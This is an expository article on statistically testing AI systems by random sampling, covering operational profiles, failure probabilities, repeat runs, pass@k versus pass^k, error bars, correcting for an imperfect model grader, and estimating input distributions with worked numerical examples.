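# Testing AI systems by sampling: continuous inputs, probabilistic outputs and the allocation of test effort

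## Why a list of pass/fail cases is not enough

Statistical testing of an AI system means running the system on a random sample of inputs and using the failures in the sample to estimate how often it will fail in use. Software reliability engineers developed the method for ordinary programs. AI systems need it more, partly because their inputs are often photographs, sensor readings or free text, which vary in more ways than anyone could list. A digital photograph is strictly a finite grid of numbers, but there are so many possible grids that testers treat the input space as continuous. Many AI systems also choose their output partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

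In most software testing, a tester writes a suite, which is a list of inputs with the correct output for each. If a case fails, somebody fixes the program and runs the list again, and the program ships once every case passes. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) set out the usual assumptions in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. A test is a single input, and repeating it always gives the same result. The specification is a set of allowed pairs of input and output, so each output is either right or wrong. The researchers knew that many real programs violate these assumptions, and proposed, for example, treating an interactive session as one long input that starts from a reset.

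Working programmers also assume that a failed case will lead them to a bug they can locate and fix. This assumption was doubtful even for ordinary software. Frankl and colleagues pointed out that programmers identify "the fault" by whatever change made the failure go away, and a different team might have changed something else.

### Which assumptions fail

A test suite can cover a large input space only if one case can stand for many. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, give the example of a car's braking system. The tester divides speed into ranges, one of them from 30 to 80 km/h, and assumes that a test at 35 km/h would have the same result at 72. Explicit rules in the code can justify this assumption, because all speeds in a range may follow the same branch. A neural network has no such branches to inspect. Its behaviour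 depends on many numerical parameters that an algorithm has adjusted to fit examples, and it can give different labels to two photographs that look identical to a person. Similarly, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning moved an older language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is the gap between extreme formats, and Zhao notes that how often real users write in the bad ones is a separate question.

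Continuous inputs undermine a pass/fail list's assumption that cases are discrete. The list also assumes that repeating a test gives the same result, which may not hold when output is random. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually draws each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, the output often varies between runs in practice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was the varying load on the server, which changes how many requests it processes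 together, and therefore the order in which it adds numbers and how it rounds them.

The researchers rewrote the calculations so that server load no longer affected the output, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slowed the server down, and a tester who rents a model over the internet cannot install it. Some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0, according to *M-GATE* (2026). Even perfect repeatability would not shrink the input space, because moving one comma in a question creates a new input.

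Different outputs can receive the same verdict. If a model says that Feynman was born in Queens on one run and in New York City on another, both answers are true, because Queens is in New York City. Verdicts can also change between runs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5 on the same 43 requirements. The overall success rate was close to 96 per cent in all three, but the number of valid answers changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. Three runs is a small sample, but these results are a reason to report a rate and to distrust any single verdict.

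The assumption of one right answer also fits free text poorly, since many different replies to a customer may be acceptable. Something still has to decide whether each output is right, and testers call it the oracle. The oracle may be a label, a rule, a person or another model, and it can be wrong.

Developers cannot locate and fix a bug in a trained network as they would in ordinary code, even if the network always gives the same answer for the same input. Wiesbrock (2026) observes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that when a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no place in the code where the error occurred. Developers can retrain the network, but this may also change its answers on inputs it used to get right.

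### The failure probability

If some failures will always remain, the useful thing to measure is how often they occur. The failure probability is the chance that the system fails on an input drawn at random from its use. If each possible input is weighted by how often it occurs in use, the failure probability is the total weight of the inputs on which the system fails.

The weights make up the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system will receive in use. Engineers of self-driving cars and trains more often use an operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is designed to work in, without probabilities. For example, a design domain might be "motorways, by day, in dry weather or rain", and a profile would add that it rains on, say, one trip in eight.

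In symbols, following the definition that Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give for traffic scenarios:

p = ∫ I(x) π(x) dx

Here p is the failure probability, x is an input, and the integral runs over the whole input space. The profile π(x) gives the density of inputs around x, and the failure indicator I(x) equals 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. If the system's output varies between runs on the same input, r(x), the probability that a single run on x fails, replaces I(x). A tester can estimate r(x) from repeat runs on x.

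We can't compute this integral directly, because we don't know I(x) for every input. But if a tester draws n inputs independently from the profile and sees k failures, k/n is an unbiased estimate of p. The tester can express the uncertainty with a confidence bound, which is a limit on p calculated by a procedure whose limits hold in a stated share of repetitions, such as 95 per cent.

The integral also splits into parts. Divide the input space into non-overlapping pieces, called strata, write w for the share of use that falls in a stratum, and number the strata 1, 2 and so on:

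p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each stratum has its own failure probability, and the overall figure is their average, weighted by use.

### Dogs and cats

Wiesbrock gives an example of the problems that wrong weights cause. A company promises a German customer that its classifier will label 90 per cent of pictures of dogs and cats correctly. The company knows from long experience that the classifier gets 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs right. The customer hires two testers, who each collect 1,000 pictures. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, but neither tester's pictures match that ratio.

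| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cats | 100 | 900 | 94 per cent |
| Mostly dogs | 900 | 100 | 86 per cent |
| Real mix | 429 | 571 | 90.7 per cent |

One tester would accept the classifier and the other would reject it, though both ran it correctly and judged every picture correctly. The formula gives a failure probability of 3/7 × 0.15 + 4/7 × 0.05, or about 0.093. Each tester's test profile, the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn, differed from the operational profile. Testing more pictures in the same proportions would only have made each tester more confident in a wrong estimate.

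Either tester could have corrected the result by weighting the dog and cat scores according to their real shares. Testers sometimes choose a lopsided test profile on purpose. In this method, called importance sampling, they draw more inputs where they expect failures and reweight afterwards to keep the estimate unbiased. The reweighted estimate is less precise if the extra tests went to the wrong place. In the mostly-cats set, the dog score comes from only 100 pictures, and the reweighted accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, against 0.9 for 1,000 pictures in the real mix.

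The distortion can be just as much of a problem with real classifiers. Wiesbrock and Großmann trained a network to recognise attributes of pedestrians, and the developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5 per cent. Test sets that covered the combinations of attributes evenly, as conventional combinatorial testing does, gave clearly different figures. Sets that followed estimated frequencies gave much closer figures, and closer still when the estimates allowed for links between attributes. All the pictures came from one collection, so the experiment shows agreement with the network's accuracy on that collection, not on actual streets.

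A model's score depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model, so a change of user can alter it just as a change of tester can. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. A weighted average gives about 73 per cent for a user who asks both kinds equally often, and about 87 per cent for one who asks nine of the easier kind for every harder one.

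### Finding faults and estimating reliability

It can still be right to test with hard or odd cases, depending on the purpose. Frankl and colleagues separate debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can remove their causes, from operational testing, which draws inputs as users would and measures how reliable the system is. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) applies the same distinction to neural networks. Zhao compares the distinction to learning to drive, where an instructor makes the pupil repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol to decide whether the pupil may drive.

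A count of faults is a poor guide to reliability because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Adams's classic study of large IBM programs found many faults that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao puts these at about a third of all faults, though Zhao and colleagues had earlier put them above 60 per cent. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

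Testers can draw tests from the operational profile or target inputs they think are likely to fail. To compare the results, suppose that all of a program's failures lie in one region of its input space, which users hit with probability q, and that one hit during testing leads to a complete repair. After t tests drawn from the operational profile, the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)ᵗ. If targeted tests each hit the region with probability d, it is q(1 − d)ᵗ, which is lower exactly when d is greater than q. With q = 0.001 and 1,000 tests, operational testing leaves an expected failure probability of 0.00037. Targeted testing leaves 0.000007 if d = 0.005, but 0.0009 if d = 0.0001, compared with 0.001 without testing. Assuming complete repair makes both methods look better than they are, especially for a neural network, where new training may introduce new failures.

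Choosing tests on a hunch, even a good one, does not give an estimate of q. A tester who looks for likely failures and finds twenty knows that the system can fail in at least twenty ways, but cannot tell how often users will meet them without going back to the profile. Coverage targets have the same weakness. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a test campaign can reach every category on its list and still leave the remaining risk unknown.

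A single failed case also means something different for each of the two purposes. One counterexample refutes the claim that a program sorts every list correctly, but passing cases prove the claim only if they include every input. Bertolino and Strigini state this limit for all testing in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*. Otherwise, proof requires formal verification, which shows mathematically that a property holds for every input in a region. For large networks, formal verification often leaves a region where it has neither proved nor disproved the property.

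A claim that the system fails on at most one input in 10,000 allows for some failures. A system that only just meets the claim will still fail at least once in 1,000 random draws about 10 per cent of the time, so one failure in 1,000 draws is weak evidence against it. One failure in the first ten draws is much stronger evidence, because such a system would fail that early in only about one test in a thousand. A failure found by deliberate search shows only that the failure rate is above zero, which was already known.

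### What fixed suites are still good for

Rerunning old cases after a change to a system quickly shows what has broken. A fixed list suits this kind of testing, called regression testing, because the inputs stay the same while the system changes. If the output varies, though, a single case that flips from pass to fail may have flipped by chance, so the tester should compare pass rates over repeat runs. Fixed benchmarks are also useful for comparing models.

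A pass/fail list also suits hard prohibitions. A rule such as "never show one customer another customer's account" allows no exceptions, so one breach is enough to stop a release without any statistics. A run with no breaches shows only that the listed attempts failed on that occasion. Where possible, it is better to enforce such a rule in ordinary code outside the model, such as a permission check, because the assumptions behind conventional testing largely hold for that code and a conventional suite can test it properly.

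### The parts of a sampling plan

European law is already moving towards statistical claims about AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (European Commission, *Article 9*). It doesn't set numerical thresholds, only that they must suit the system's purpose. According to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the duty applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

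The legal requirement that thresholds be "prior defined" is also good statistics. A tester who moves the threshold after seeing the results, or keeps testing until they look good, can no longer rely on a 95 per cent bound being right 95 per cent of the time. Testers therefore need a sampling plan, a rule fixed in advance for drawing inputs, repeating runs, computing the estimate and stopping. Zhao lists ten modelling choices behind a reliability claim, and a plan can take them in roughly the same order, since most of the later choices depend on earlier ones. Zhao illustrates them with a language model that answers customers' billing questions.

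1. State the claim, with the system version, the users, the highest acceptable failure probability and the confidence required. The billing model passes only if the 95 per cent upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5 per cent, a threshold that Zhao offers purely as an illustration.
2. Decide what counts as one input. Here it is a whole conversation about one dispute, and the plan must say how it ends and what the system forgets before the next.
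3. Define failure and choose the oracle. Wrong billing advice counts as serious, and so does a false report that the dispute is settled. The plan must also say whether handing the customer to a human is acceptable.
4. Describe the operational profile, from records of real use where they exist.
5. Choose the test profile and any strata, and record the weights that lead back to the operational profile.
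6. Set the number of repeat runs for each input.
7. Choose the formula for the estimate and its confidence bound. It must allow for dependence, because 2,000 conversations that share customers or a server fault can carry far less information than 2,000 independent ones.
8. Fix the number of tests and the rule for stopping.
9. List the changes that would make the result out of date, among them new model weights, a new system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), a different filter or a shift in what customers ask.

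## Defining failure when outputs are graded or vary between runs

The formula for the failure probability requires each input to be marked as a pass or a fail. This is easy when a classifier labels a dog as a cat. It is harder when a steering network's output is off by two degrees, when a weather model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, or when a language model answers a question correctly on seven runs out of ten.

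### A distance from the truth

A network that predicts a number, such as a steering angle, is almost never exactly right, so the tester has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, call the absolute difference between the predicted and true values the offset, and leave the tolerance to be set for each application. A tester can derive the tolerance from the harm an error would cause. A car travelling at 20 metres a second and pointing 1.7 degrees away from the direction of its lane drifts about 60 centimetres sideways in a second. If it has 60 centimetres to spare and needs a second to correct its course, any steering error that turns it by more than 1.7 degrees is a failure.

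A threshold treats an error just over the limit the same as a huge one. Two networks may both exceed a 5-degree tolerance on 2 per cent of frames, one by a single degree and the other by 35. Guerriero and colleagues avoid the threshold by averaging the squared offsets, which gives large errors extra weight. But very different patterns of error can have the same average. A network that is always 2 degrees out has a mean squared error of 4, and so does one that is exact on 99 per cent of frames and 20 degrees out on the rest. With a 5-degree tolerance, only the second network ever fails, on 1 per cent of frames.

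The offset also leaves out the direction of the error. Errors that alternate between left and right may cancel out, while errors of the same size that are all to the left take the car off the road. Storing the signed error for every input adds almost no overhead, and the tester can then apply the agreed tolerance and still see how many passes were near misses.

### A stated probability

A single forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain cannot be proved wrong by the outcome, because it allows for both a wet day and a dry one, so the tester has to judge many forecasts together. A system is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it states. The tester can check this by sorting the forecasts into bins by stated probability and comparing the probabilities in each bin with how often the events happened.

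Suppose a weather model forecasts an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of 200 days, and rain falls on 144 of them, or 72 per cent. If the model were calibrated and the days independent, the observed share would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. A gap of at least 8 points would arise by chance about once in 200 tests. Real wet days come in spells, so they are not independent, and the evidence against calibration is somewhat weaker.

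When each bin holds few forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated system can look miscalibrated. With 200 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, the average gap between its forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies would be about 7 percentage points. A criterion such as "average gap below 5 points" would usually reject it, so the tester should compare the gap with the one expected from chance alone.

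Calibration isn't enough, either. Where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a model that says 30 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to take an umbrella. A proper scoring rule exposes this. It is a score whose expected value is best when the system states the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is t, the expected score is

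t(1 − q)² + (1 − t)q² = (q − t)² + t(1 − t)

The term (q − t)² is zero only when q = t, and t(1 − t) does not depend on q. Absolute error, |q − y|, isn't proper, though it looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is t + q(1 − 2t), so when the true chance is 70 per cent, a system gets the best expected score by always reporting 100 per cent.

The model that forecasts 30 per cent every day has an average Brier score of 0.21. This is a natural baseline, and a tester can set the maximum acceptable average score below it. The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, so it suits uses where overconfidence is dangerous.

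If a tester counts a forecast as correct whenever it gave more than 50 per cent probability to what happened, a forecast of 51 per cent scores the same as one of 99 per cent. Pass-or-fail scoring makes sense if the system acts on a cut-off. If a car brakes whenever the stated probability of a pedestrian exceeds 10 per cent, each decision to brake or not is right or wrong, and the tester can count the wrong ones.

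### Runs that disagree

When the output is random, the failure probability is the average over inputs of r(x), the chance that a single run on input x fails. A question that a language model gets wrong on three runs out of ten counts as 0.3 of a failure, so no threshold is needed. Some testers add one anyway by running each input several times and recording the majority verdict, which is suitable only if the product itself takes a majority vote. If every input failed on 40 per cent of runs, majority verdicts over many runs would show almost no failures, even though a product that runs each input once would fail 40 per cent of the time.

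Lowering the temperature to remove randomness can change a system's performance and still leave variation between runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out programming tasks, ten times each on 500 tasks. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 per cent at temperature 0, where its scores still ranged from 18.2 to 21.4 per cent between runs.

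### How many repeat runs

The value of a repeat run depends on where the variation comes from. Let B be the variance of r(x) between inputs, and let W be the variance between runs on the same input, averaged over all inputs. For pass/fail verdicts, the variance within a single input is r(x)(1 − r(x)), and B and W add up to p(1 − p). If half of all inputs always fail and the rest never do, B is 0.25 and W is zero, so a second run adds no information. If every input fails half the time, B is zero and W is 0.25, so repeating an old input is as good as trying a new one.

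Tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between runs and between questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which language models averaged about 83 per cent. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models were more consistent on questions about simple tables than on questions about formal logic, but their success varied more from one table question to another.

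With n inputs and k runs on each (k now counts runs, not failures), the variance of the mean is

(B + W/k) / n

More inputs reduce both parts, while more runs per input reduce only W. The best balance depends on cost. Let a new input cost c, which covers finding it and working out the right answer, and let each run cost s, which covers computing time and judging the output. A budget T buys T/(c + ks) inputs, so the variance is

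(B + W/k)(c + ks) / T = (Bc + Ws + Bsk + Wc/k) / T

Only Bsk and Wc/k change with k. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

k = √( (c/s) × (W/B) )

Take a system with B = 0.04 and W = 0.09, which means that it fails on about 15 per cent of runs. If a new input costs nine times as much as a run, the best k is √(9 × 2.25), or 4.5. A budget worth 1,400 runs would buy the following:

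| Runs per input | Inputs | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 127 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 73 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 48 | 3.0 |

Anything from two to ten runs per input is nearly as good as the best number, k. The costs matter more. If new inputs are free because the company has plenty of labelled records, one run each is best. If a person has to read every output, the cost per output, s, is large and the best k is lower.

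Real systems may gain less from repetition than the one in the worked case. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the same formula and apply it to 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. For the median model, W was only about a third of B, so a cost ratio of nine would make the best k a little under two. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed that model's confidence interval by 14 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in the worked case. On about 80 per cent of problems, all five runs passed or all five failed. The models ran at a fairly low temperature, 0.3, and few problems were of medium difficulty, so these figures may not apply to other systems.

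A tester rarely knows B and W in advance, and one run per input can't separate them. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs on each input. If f is the failure rate over k runs on one input, the average of f(1 − f) × k/(k − 1) across inputs estimates W. The variance of f across inputs, minus W/k, estimates B.

Outputs also vary with the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) considers how to divide a test budget among questions, phrasings and repeat runs. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72 per cent of the variance. Reallocating the budget among questions and phrasings roughly halved the error.

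### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers can also use repeat runs to measure how often a system succeeds at least once in k tries, known as pass@k, or on all k, known as pass^k. If g out of m runs on an input succeeded, the unbiased estimates for that input are

at least once: 1 − C(m − g, k) / C(m, k)

every time: C(g, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. The tester then averages over inputs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses 20 tries on each of 507 business tasks, which leaves room for fairly large values of k. Simply raising the observed success rate to the power k gives estimates that are too high on average. With ten successes in 20 tries, it gives 3.1 per cent for five successes in a row, while the unbiased formula gives 1.6.

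The two measures can differ widely. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, with a different set of supporting software, solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on a single try, 52.9 per cent at least once in five tries and 15.5 per cent all five times. If every task had the same 34.4 per cent chance of success, the last two figures would be 88 per cent and 0.5 per cent. They are closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. The tester must therefore apply the formulas to each input before averaging.

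Success at least once in k attempts is a fair measure when something reliable, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, can pick out the good attempt and the bad ones do no damage. It is the wrong measure for a safety claim, because one dangerous answer in five can harm a patient even if the other four are good. A safety claim needs success on all k attempts, where k is the number of times the system will face the input. If an attacker can retry a forbidden request 100 times, the relevant measure is the chance that the system refuses all 100.

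Facing one input k times is also different from facing k different inputs. For inputs drawn independently from the profile, the chance of no failure is (1 − p)ᵏ. DeepSWE-preview would solve all of five different tasks only 0.5 per cent of the time, against 15.5 per cent for the same task five times. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a stated number of future tasks. By that definition, a system that fails on one task in 1,000 on average has a reliability of only 37 per cent over 1,000 tasks. The calculation assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't apply to agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

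### Error bars

Miller's paper, the usual starting point for error bars on language-model scores, treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population. The tester averages the runs on each question, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by √n to get the standard error. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. Because the averages already reflect both B and W, the tester doesn't need to estimate either separately.

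A common mistake is to pool all the runs as if they were independent. Zhou and colleagues had 495 runs for each model and prompt, but on only 99 problems. Pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone, where only W/(nk) matters. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. NIST calls accuracy on new problems generalized accuracy, and accuracy on the fixed set benchmark accuracy. A failure probability under an operational profile is a claim about new inputs, so it needs the wider interval.

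Sometimes the tester only wants the score on a fixed list of tasks, as in regression testing, and a few repeats are still worthwhile. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs on each task always agreed, one run per task would give the exact score, but the tester couldn't know that without repeating some tasks. The researchers therefore run every task once, repeat a random 220, and use the number of disagreements to set the width of the interval around the score. They tested this on recorded results for 16 model configurations. In 15 of them, the intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs drawn at random from the full set, and the median reduction was 31 per cent.

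In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using Miller's interval on small test sets. The interval's factor of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a normal distribution. In their simulations of 100-question tests, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time.

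That shortfall is modest, but the formula fails for scores of 0 or 100 per cent, which small safety tests often produce. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, both of which give a lower limit of about 84 per cent in this case. They accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions, but the alternatives are just as easy to compute for independent pass/fail results, so there is little reason not to use them at any size. Averages over repeat runs are not pass/fail results and need a statistical model that allows for both B and W.

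Inputs that come in groups can cause a much larger error. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to get several questions wrong. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the mean score. The sum includes every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction made DROP's standard error 3.05 times as large, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The corrected standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one for MGSM, which repeats 250 school maths problems in ten languages, and 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test. For the billing model, a group might be all the conversations with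 one customer.

The clustered formula needs many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were too narrow on small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size they tried.

The best way to compare two versions of a system is to run both on the same inputs and calculate the standard error of the differences between their scores. By Miller's formula, using the same inputs halves the variance of the difference if the two versions' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

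### A grader that makes mistakes

Error bars like these rest on the assumption that the oracle is always right. For free text, the oracle is often another language model, which can grade thousands of answers cheaply but gets some of them wrong. Repeating the tests averages out grading mistakes that vary at random between runs, but if the grader consistently favours wrong answers or rejects right ones, more tests narrow the error bars without removing the bias.

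Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the grader's sensitivity u, the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity v, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the system's true accuracy is a, the grader will pass a share h = au + (1 − a)(1 − v) of all answers. Solving for a gives

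a = (h + v − 1) / (u + v − 1)

If a grader passes 90 per cent of right answers and rejects 70 per cent of wrong ones, its raw pass rate can be corrected for these errors. When it passes 87 per cent of a system's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.87 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 95 per cent, so the failure rate is 5 per cent instead of 13. For a weak system, the raw pass rate is too high. The same grader would pass 48 per cent of answers from a system that is right 30 per cent of the time.

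The tester has to estimate u and v from answers that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. With n automatically graded answers, and human labels on m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[ h(1 − h)/n + (1 − a)² v(1 − v)/m₀ + a² u(1 − u)/m₁ ] / (u + v − 1)²

In the example, 1,000 graded answers and 100 human labels of each kind would give a standard error of 5.1 percentage points, which is too large to measure a failure rate of 5 per cent. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers, with no automatic grader, the standard error would be 1.5 points.

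Automatic grading has this problem whenever failures are rare. Lee and colleagues work out when it is better to use human labels to correct for the grader's errors than to grade test answers directly, assuming that automatic grading is free and unlimited. For a grader that is right 95 per cent of the time on both right and wrong answers, correction is better only if the system's accuracy is between about 6 and 94 per cent. Roughly, the grader must make mistakes less often than the system does. They tested seven graders against human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was good enough to beat human labelling. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

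The correction can also fail because a grader's accuracy depends on which model's answers it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader by J = u + v − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5. The correction divides by J, so a mismatch between the calibration and the model being graded causes a larger error when J is small. In the biology tests, using one model's calibration for both could reverse the comparison, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. A new version of a system therefore needs its own sample of human labels, at least until the tester has checked that the grader is equally accurate on both versions.

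## Modelling the inputs the system will meet in use

The failure probability depends on the operational profile, so a tester needs an estimate of the profile before drawing test inputs. John Musa, a software reliability engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described how to build one in a 1993 article, *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*. The tester works out in turn who buys the system, who uses it, in which modes they run it, which functions they use in each mode, and which operations the program then carries out. At each step, the tester estimates shares that add up to 100 per cent, then multiplies them along the chain. If households start 60 per cent of the conversations with a billing system, and 30 per cent of those are about late fees, then households asking about late fees account for 18 per cent of conversations.

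With conventional software, this chain ends in a finite list of operations, but with AI it ends in categories such as "late fees" or "fog". Each category covers an endless variety of conversations or photographs, so the tester still needs a way to draw individual inputs. These inputs can come from records of real use, from a probability distribution fitted to such records, or from a model of the design domain that experts build.

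### Records of real use

If a company has logged a representative set of real inputs, the tester can draw from the log at random without writing the profile down. Each kind of input then turns up about as often as in use. Only the drawn inputs need a verdict, which helps when verdicts are hard to obtain. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* gives the example of a hospital that wants to check a foreign supplier's network for reading MRI scans. The hospital can easily scan its own patients, but may need a biopsy to find out whether a growth is malignant. The researchers propose labelling a subset of scans that resembles the whole collection, as judged by the values in the network's last hidden layer, just before the output. In their experiments on image classifiers, this took about half as many labels as simple random sampling for the same precision.

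Counting the records in a log also gives the weights of the strata. If a stratum has a share w of use, its share in N independent records has a standard error of √(w(1 − w)/N). For example, if 2 per cent of pictures in use show fog, the share measured from a log of 10,000 pictures has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Rare kinds of input may not appear in the log at all. One that makes up a thousandth of use has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 1,000 records. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the share of use made up of missing kinds by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the number of records. If 150 topics appear only once among 10,000 conversations, about 1.5 per cent of new conversations will be on topics that the log doesn't contain, and resampling the log to make a bigger test set will not add them.

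A large log can also be unrepresentative. One recorded between May and September contains no snow, and 10,000 video frames from a single journey amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent records. Logs of an older product reflect what people had learned to ask of that product, and use may change again after the new system is released.

### Fitting a density

Sometimes a tester needs to know how common a particular region of the input space is, or wants inputs that lie between the recorded ones. Kernel density estimation provides both. It places a small smooth bump on every record and averages the bumps:

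π̂(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

In this formula, n is the number of records xᵢ, d is how many numbers describe each record, K is the shape of the bump, usually a normal curve, and h is its width. For three recorded train speeds of 60, 62 and 90 km/h, with h = 5, the estimated density is 0.052 at 61 km/h and 0.0015 at 75 km/h, so speeds near 61 are estimated to be about 35 times as common as speeds near 75. To draw a new speed, the tester picks one of the three records at random and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 km/h.

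If h is too small, the estimate only repeats the records, and if it is too large, it blurs real differences. A common remedy is to set some records aside and choose the h that gives them the highest density.

The method works badly when each input consists of many numbers, because the records are then too far apart. Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook on density estimation gives the sample sizes needed to estimate the density at the centre of a normal distribution with a relative mean squared error below 0.1. This takes 4 records in one dimension and 842,000 in ten. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. Adding noise to its pixels also produces a grainy copy of the same scene instead of the different scene the tester wanted.

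For images, testers therefore first train a network to compress each picture into a few features, and fit the density to those. A second network, or a search for the nearest recorded picture, turns a sampled set of features back into an image. The fitted profile cannot give the right weight to a cause of failure that the features leave out, such as raindrops on the lens. Even a network's own features may be too many. Researchers testing labelling by the last hidden layer found the records sparse there too, and matched the distribution approximately by another method.

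### An expert model of a railway

For systems with no operating log, such as a driverless train that has never run, Wiesbrock proposes a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON). An ontology is a structured description of the things that can occur in a design domain, with their attributes and relations. PEON assigns a probability to every combination of attributes, which turns the design domain into an operational profile.

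In the train example, the modeller first lists the entities: weather, track, signals, road crossings, stations, woods, the train itself and cars. Each entity has attributes, and each attribute has a few named classes, which stand for ranges of real values. A track, for instance, has a category (urban, regional, freight or high-speed) and between three and seven parts, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Choosing one class for every attribute gives an abstract test case, such as a high-speed line of five long, nearly straight parts on a cold, clear morning.

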